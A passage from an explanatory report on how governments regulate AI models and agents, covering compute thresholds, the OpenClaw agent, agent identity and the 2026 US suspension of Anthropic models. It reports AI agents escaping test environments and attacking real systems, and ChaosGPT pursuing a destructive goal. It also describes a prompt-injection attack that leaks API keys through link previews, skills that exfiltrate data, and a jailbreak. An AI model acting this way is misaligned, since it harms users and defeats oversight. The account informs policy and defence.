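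The company that made the original model used far more compute. If it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,000 times as much.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build from them. An agent is a system, and its builder may have duties for the system but none for the model inside it.

A general-purpose AI model, under Article 3 of the Act, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 add a rule of thumb: a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Its provider, usually the company that trained it and put it on the market, has four duties:

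- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training material

If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or number of business users.

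Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two of the four duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary of training material. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Providers lose the exemption if their model poses a systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, they also lose it if they forbid commercial use or charge for the model, even indirectly, for example by requiring users to buy support.

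The largest open-weight models may therefore not qualify. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens of training. If Moonshot AI trained it on more than that, EU law requires the company to do the same testing and incident reporting as OpenAI, unless it can rebut the presumption.

The five-person team does not take on these duties by fine-tuning the model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original training. The number of active parameters is the same in both calculations, so the team can compare token counts. It fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens, and the threshold is 10 trillion.

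A team that cannot estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed limit instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The five people's compute is about one eleventh of the lower limit. A modifier who exceeded the limit would have to document only the changes, not the whole model.

The agent is also mostly exempt if the team publishes it under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover prohibited uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, or the Act's transparency rules. If the agent writes to people, the team must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

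The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A withdrawal order would not affect copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

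### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

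At the rental prices above, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million to $200 million, so nobody would reach the threshold by accident. The five people would have to repeat their fine-tuning about 34,000 times to reach it. SB 53 also covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so someone who makes a small change to another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer under the California law.

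New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The original version would not have covered the five people either, because their compute cost a few thousand dollars.

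Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state measures with a federal draft from June 2026 and finds that they define a frontier model and a large developer in largely the same way. SB 315 was then awaiting the governor's signature. In Utah, a bill with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

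### The proposed federal law

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have put most of its mandatory duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the draft would cover. Because the threshold is based on revenue alone, a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell could train a frontier model without taking on those duties, a gap that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the "Ilya loophole".

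In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill that closes this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and companies in each tier also owe the duties of those below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
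| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed outside assessor continuing access |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. The base tier has no minimum revenue, so a start-up would have to file reports as soon as it crossed the compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could also temporarily stop a frontier developer from developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

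None of this would apply to the five people, because their original model would need about 340 trillion tokens of training to pass 10²⁶ operations. But the bill is less clear than California's law about someone who fine-tunes a model that is already above the threshold. The bill counts the original training run toward the total and does not explicitly require the new developer to have used that much compute. A court would probably not treat five people with a few rented chips as having trained a frontier model. If it did, they would have to produce a report on the model and report incidents, because the lowest tier has no revenue requirement.

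On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the July bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The main reported change is that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties covering AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

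These accounts mention no change to the thresholds, and ten days after the summary appeared, Broadband Breakfast still gave the compute threshold as 10²⁶. Trahan had not released the full text by then, so the July figures are the best available guide to who would be covered.

The change to state law could matter more to small developers than the thresholds. Under the July bill, federal law might override a state's attempt to extend incident reporting to smaller models. Under the November version, the state could argue that its law should stand because it is stricter. Congress would still have to decide whether covering more developers counts as being stricter.

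Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The bill will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have no compute or revenue threshold. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content. The provider must use lawfully obtained training data, act against illegal content and handle complaints. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, regulators apply this requirement to most public chatbots.

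A five-person team that launched such a service in China would have these duties from its first day. If it used an unmodified filed model through the owner's servers, it would usually need only a simpler local registration. A team that fine-tuned and hosted the model itself would generally have to file its own version.

The measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they exclude internal tools and services sold only abroad. The measures regulate services, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as one.

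The assessment's content also limits its value. The national standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which mainly check what a model writes, such as political or discriminatory text. An agent that refuses to discuss forbidden subjects could pass most of these questions and still be good at breaking into computers.

If the five people publish their agent as free software outside China, the laws apply to them as follows:

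| Law | What brings a developer under it | Duties of the five people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Providing a general-purpose model, or modifying one with over a third of its original compute | None |
| EU AI Act, systems | Depends on what the system does | Disclosure if the agent deals with people; more for high-risk uses later |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
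| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier tiers by revenue and spending | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a generative AI service to the mainland public | None, unless they open such a service |

Governments have also begun to write rules specifically for agents, and some of these apply to small builders.

### Laws that apply at any size

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access someone else's computer without permission to obtain information. Using an agent is no defence for a person who orders a break-in. If the agent breaks in while doing a harmless task, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended it.

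People who publish a tool usually commit no crime when a stranger misuses it, but the law differs between countries. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing it is likely to help someone commit a computer crime. If a small team trained an agent to write exploits and advertised it on a criminal forum, they could be guilty before anyone used it. Publishing a general programming agent would carry much less legal risk.

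The US government can impose civil penalties for dealing with a sanctioned person even if the seller did not know who the customer was. A small American team that sells access to its agent would therefore need to check whether its customers are sanctioned. Publishing the agent for free carries less risk because US sanctions law largely exempts published information.

If an agent harms someone by accident, the victim can sue its developers for negligence in most American states. The victim must show that the developers owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the loss. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but a disclaimer binds only the people who accept the licence. It does not bind a company that never installed the agent but had files deleted by it.

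The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier by treating software as a product. An injured consumer must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. If the five people start charging for their agent, they lose this exemption.

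Companies that use the agent have duties of their own. The AI Act uses the term "deployer" for a person or organisation that uses an AI system for professional purposes. Deployers must label deepfakes and, in some cases, AI-written articles on matters of public interest. A deployer of a high-risk system must also arrange human supervision, follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. They will apply to a small recruitment agency even if its agent was built by five volunteers who have almost no duties themselves.

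US states also regulate how companies use AI, and these laws can apply to a small company that would never train a large model. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade group's count cited by Broadband Breakfast, far more than the few that concern frontier models. These laws also change quickly. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a version based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

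### Do compute thresholds measure the right thing?

Thresholds let developers know which duties will apply before training begins, because they can estimate their compute in advance. They also spare a team of five who spent $5,000 on fine-tuning from having to pay for a yearly audit that only a much larger company, such as one with billions in revenue, could afford. Without a threshold, regulators would have to deal with hundreds of thousands of published models.

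The main weakness is that compute is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques applied after training improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If the five people achieved such a gain, their model of 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 4.4 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold. But the fine-tuning would raise the compute counted under the law by only 0.03%, and the scaffold would add nothing. Even a gain confined to one kind of task may make the agent dangerous if that task is hacking.

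Better training methods cause a similar problem for whole models. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, was trained with less compute than either the European or the American threshold, and even GPT-5 took less than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company such as Moonshot can therefore publish a very capable model without having any obligations under the American laws.

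The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time. It requires officials to consider efficiency gains when they review the thresholds, but allows them only to raise the thresholds. If training a dangerous ability came to need only a tenth of the compute, officials could not lower the compute threshold to match.

Lowering the limit to cover the five people would not help much either, because a criminal group would ignore a duty to publish a safety report and thousands of harmless developers would have to write one. The more serious gap concerns companies that publish the weights of powerful models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. There are few enough of these companies for regulators to deal with them individually.

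A legislature can cover small developers by basing a law's scope on what a model can do. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by ability instead of compute and would include systems that combine several models. In the EU, the European Commission's power to designate models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP serves a similar purpose.

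Ability is harder to measure, however, and a developer may not know whether the law applies until after testing the finished model. The result also depends on the scaffold, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so the same model could fall on either side of a legal limit. Regulators would have to test a model with the best scaffold they could find, and retest it when someone published a better one.

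## How have governments responded to AI agents that anyone can install?

Laws based on training compute do not cover OpenClaw, a free agent program, because it contains no model. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. By March 2026, Chinese cloud companies were offering their own versions, and Chinese authorities were telling banks not to install OpenClaw. Governments have since responded mainly with advice and voluntary standards. The few compulsory measures apply almost entirely to employers and companies rather than to people who run an agent at home.

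### What OpenClaw is and how it spread

Steinberger released the program as Warelay on 24 November 2025 and soon renamed it Clawdis, then Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January.

OpenClaw is a scaffold that connects to whichever model the user chooses, as CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* (2026) explains. The model can be hosted, such as Claude or GPT, or open-weight, such as DeepSeek's. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, takes tasks through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or WeChat, and reports the results in the same chat. With the user's permission, it can read files, email and calendars and act through the user's accounts.

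Users extend the agent with add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions for the model on how to do a certain job and which tools to use. Some come with the program, and users can write others or download them from strangers. Because a skill consists largely of instructions, a malicious author can simply include one for the agent to send the user's files to someone else.

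By 2 March 2026, about 247,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub, and developers had made 47,700 copies to work on. Nine days later, the star count had passed 260,000, according to the Longgang government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026). A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest. The number of people who run OpenClaw is unknown. Fortune (2026) reports that China's biggest cloud providers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all adopted the program or a spin-off within several weeks.

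AutoGPT, an earlier agent of this kind, appeared in March 2023. It had GPT-4 divide a goal into steps and work through them, but it often lost track of the goal or repeated the same step. An anonymous user soon made a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it had no way to get a weapon and could not carry out a long plan. OpenClaw's users have much better models and give the agent access to their accounts, so its mistakes have more serious effects.

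In February 2026, Steinberger joined OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, which would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely", according to *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026). Hiring him gave OpenAI little control over the existing program. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, so nobody can withdraw it.

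### How it fails

Some of OpenClaw's failures involved no attacker. One user complained that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore what it could do and join websites made for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches.

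OpenClaw is also a good target for prompt injection because it can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way. For example, an agent that cannot contact the outside world may follow an instruction hidden in a stranger's text, but it cannot send the data to the attacker.

ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, describes one such attack in its *Warning for OpenClaw Users*. The user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and writes a link to the attacker's website, with a secret such as an API key in the address. Telegram and Discord can fetch links automatically to show a preview, so the secret reaches the attacker even if the user never clicks the link.

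ThaiCERT also warns about fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub. Researchers at the networking company Cisco tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. They concluded that the public collection of skills lacked enough checks to keep malicious ones out. One of OpenClaw's maintainers advised people who cannot use a command line not to run the program.

Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made OpenClaw easier for these people to install. The technology site The Register found that it still stored passwords and API keys unencrypted. Its sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, was off by default. These reports come from individual users and tests, and nobody has published a reliable count of people who lost data or money.

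### China's warnings and subsidies

China's cyber emergency centre advised authorities, state-owned companies and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*. The industry ministry published security guidelines through its vulnerability database, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

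Private notices to state bodies went further. Bloomberg's unnamed sources, quoted in The Star, said some employees of state banks and government agencies were barred from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used their employer's network, while other notices only required staff to get approval first. Reuters could not immediately verify this account, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), but the emergency centre's public warning makes it more credible.

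The Chinese state was acting mainly as an employer protecting its own data, and a private company or a student could still install the program, so "ban" is too strong a word for the policy as a whole. One source said the policy also covered the families of military personnel, which would be a rare case of a government restricting what people do with an agent at home.

Local governments meanwhile offered money to people who built on OpenClaw. On 7 March 2026, the Longgang district of Shenzhen published draft measures for developers and "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder. They included three months of free computing power and up to 2 million yuan ($290,800) for companies that contribute important code to leading international AI projects. The district would also pay 30% of a one-person company's spending on large models, up to 1 million yuan a year. A founder would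 have to spend about 3.3 million yuan ($485,000) to receive the full amount, so few one-person companies are likely to reach the limit.

The largest sum on offer was 10 million yuan. Longgang's announcement describes it as an equity investment, which would give the investor a share of the company, although Fortune calls it a grant. Two days after Longgang, a high-tech zone in Wuxi proposed twelve measures worth up to 5 million yuan each, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The Wuxi government (2026) also advertised up to three years of free office space for one-person companies.

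These policies conflict less than they seem to, because officials kept an immature program away from state data while letting entrepreneurs take the risk of experimenting with it. But a start-up's customers also bear some of that risk, and a subsidy for using models gives the founder no reason to use them carefully.

### China's later rules on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry issued national guidelines on agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The guidelines divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may make alone. They do not assign particular actions to these groups, which leaves open whether an agent may make a payment or delete a file by itself.

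Supervision would depend on how the agent is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filings, tests and product recalls. For everyday and office use, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An OpenClaw agent that sorts someone's email would probably fall into this second, more lightly supervised category, even if it can also read their bank statements.

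The full translation of China's guidelines in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reads more like a work programme than a set of rules. It lists detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents among research tasks, and it contains no fines or compliance deadline for developers. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, however, describes the guidelines as rules that require developers to improve their ability to detect and block such behaviour.

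In June, China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The standard covers an agent's full lifecycle, from registration and credentialing to its use of outside services (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*). China's cybersecurity standards body has also drafted a guide to deploying and using open-source agents like OpenClaw (MLex, *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*).

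China may next introduce a compulsory standard for AI agents. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had approved a project to write one. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India. The standard could bind Chinese companies that sell agents, such as Tencent or MiniMax. It would be much harder to enforce against the foundation that maintains OpenClaw or a person who downloads the program from GitHub.

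Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed a pact on personal data and agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, a research institute under the industry ministry and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a broader convention with 20 founding organisations. Its eight commitments include better defences against attacks, but also faster deployment of agents in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

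Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents exaggerated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or switch it off. These controls work if the person in charge sets them and the agent cannot get around them, but a hobbyist may not set any and a criminal may not want to. Chinese officials have begun to take the risk of agents getting around their limits more seriously. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

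### American standards and allied guidance

The US government has concentrated on voluntary standards. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, launched a programme on standards, open protocols and security research for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists wider adoption and American dominance as goals alongside security. Any resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

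In August, NIST described how people misuse existing login systems with agents. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises NIST's advice. If a user gives an agent a password, it is hard to establish later whether the user or the agent made a payment. Long-lived access keys are easy to steal from a settings file. An agent with all of its user's permissions can delete data it did not need for its task.

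NIST also doubts that asking a person to approve each step will keep agents safe, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. It suggests approving a range of actions in advance and stopping the agent if it goes outside that range. This complicates the Chinese principle that users should have the final say, because a user who clicks "allow" fifty times a day is hardly exercising that control.

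On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving AI agents (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The agencies advise organisations to restrict network access, be able to stop an agent quickly, and expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their controls. By then, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI because a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

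The document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody told it to take and that breaks its operator's rules or safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition. An OpenClaw agent that leaks a password after reading a malicious web page does not, because the attacker instructed it to.

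In December 2025, cyber agencies in the US, Australia and several allied countries published voluntary joint guidance for operators of power stations, factories and similar sites on using AI, including agents, in industrial control systems. Singapore issued a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it and to make particular people accountable for it. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's framework with China's more top-down approach.

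The EU and South Korea have binding AI laws, but they do little about private use. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require some organisations that maintain open-source software for commercial use to have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, mostly from December 2027. These requirements may cover the OpenClaw Foundation, though such organisations face no fines. They would not have covered Steinberger when he was giving away a program on his own.

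| Measure | Whom it addresses | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese notices on OpenClaw | State employers and their staff | Yes, as bans or a need for approval |
| Longgang and Wuxi subsidies | Developers and small companies | No |
| Chinese guidelines of May 2026 | Officials, developers and providers | Not by themselves |
| Planned Chinese safety standard | Probably developers and providers | Yes, if adopted |
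| NIST's work on agent identity | Organisations that use agents; standards bodies | No |
| US incident practices | Organisations that train or test agents | No |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and professional users | Yes |

### Could governments register every agent?

Several governments want agents to carry identifiers. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten principles for this. Each agent would have an identity separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. It would receive only the access it needs, for a limited time, and keep a record of its actions that it could not alter (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*).

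Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. It registers the agent and gets a digital credential that names the company and sets a spending limit. When the agent requests a payment, the bank checks that the credential is genuine and the amount is within the limit, then records which agent made the payment. If the agent misbehaves, the company can cancel the credential without changing anyone's password. Some systems also tie the credential to a secret key on the agent's machine, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. This would make stolen access less useful to attackers like the ShinyHunters affiliates.

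Existing standards provide some of these functions, but NIST acknowledges that they do not yet satisfy all ten principles. China's plans are also incomplete. Its May guidelines only propose exploring registration platforms, which would record an agent's developer, abilities and certificates. Its new five-year plan calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not yet settle how to authenticate an agent or prove that it is authorized to act for someone, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

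Chinese digital identity rules that take effect on 1 March 2027 encourage organisations to verify agents through the national system, but the reported wording does not require it. Estonia has also announced plans for agent identity codes, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer can ignore all of this. No company sees what the model does, and the agent can use its owner's accounts as if it were the owner. NIST admits that agents running under a user's own account are hard to track in a central register. It doesn't expect people to stop using these agents, so it recommends running them in sandboxes that limit what they can access.

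Even compulsory registration would depend on the services that agents use to enforce it. A bank could refuse any agent without a registration credential, which would give honest hobbyists a reason to register. But a missing credential would not show whether a visitor is a person or an agent pretending to be one.

Detecting those agents is difficult because most visitors are human. Suppose a website has 1 million human visitors and 1,000 unregistered agents. If its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it flags 900 agents and 10,000 people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged are human. The website could avoid these mistakes by asking everyone to prove their identity, but then nobody could visit anonymously.

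Criminals can also get around the check. The gangs that used AI agents in 2026 often entered with stolen passwords or keys, and an agent that exploits a flaw in a server may never reach a login page. Registration is mainly useful for tracing people who are willing to register their agents. It could help investigators after an accident with a registered agent, and it would let a company cut off its own agent quickly.

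Safer software would probably protect well-meaning private users more than a register would. The operators of the skills collection could remove malicious add-ons before anyone downloads them, and OpenClaw's developers could turn the sandbox on by default. Both changes would protect hobbyists who have never heard of NIST, whichever model the agent runs on. But someone who wants the agent to attack others could turn the sandbox off.

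## Can governments control who obtains a capable model?

A government can force a company to switch off a hosted model within hours, as the United States did in June 2026. But nobody can recall weights that are already public, and the strongest public ones now come from Chinese companies, which release them without seeking US approval. Most American proposals since then would therefore limit which models Americans may use or buy, and would do little about a criminal who has already downloaded one.

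### The 2025 control on model weights

An export control requires companies to get a government licence before they send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In January 2025, shortly before it left office, the Biden administration added entry 4E091 to the American list. The entry covered the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory would have needed a licence to copy such weights to a data centre in most foreign countries, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

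The entry did not cover published weights, because American export rules generally do not apply to information that anyone can obtain. It also did not cover unpublished models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download that one instead.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The administration complained that the rule, which also capped exports of AI chips, had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two models a year later, its list had no working entry for them.

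Enforcing 4E091 would have made little difference to most outside builders, because they download published weights or pay to use hosted models, and the control applied to neither. It mainly affected where American laboratories could keep their own weights.

### How the US government had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model does well enough, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

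The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. Only one part of the order deals directly with malicious outside builders. In it, Trump directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers.

The ban on compulsory licences applied only to the new scheme, and the Commerce Department had other powers. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

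The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could have access, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not tell its users' nationalities.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. The company wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders have only its description to judge by, because the government gave the company no details in writing.

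White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. The officials later accepted less, and on 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had examined the risk of the model reaching the wrong people and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

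The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. By then, Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

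OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. In late June, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American organisations that the White House had vetted. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI had not planned any restriction and made the change at the White House's request. No licence requirement forced OpenAI to comply, but Anthropic had just lost two products overnight.

Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". The requirements did not become much clearer in the following months. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had still not published its testing framework in mid-October.

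These episodes show that a government can act against a hosted model quickly, but only crudely. The June directive took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend computers, including people in allied countries. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but these checks stop only people who use their own identity. The ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys to attack other organisations, so a nationality check would have shown Anthropic the nationality of the keys' rightful owner.

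### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June directive also relied on a reading of export law that no court has confirmed. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an unprecedented attempt to control the mere use of a model. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to explain his authority.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a single company that certain exports need a licence. According to Harvard Law Review, that regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, such as Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners from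 every country, and Lutnick did not explain in it which military-intelligence uses the models served.

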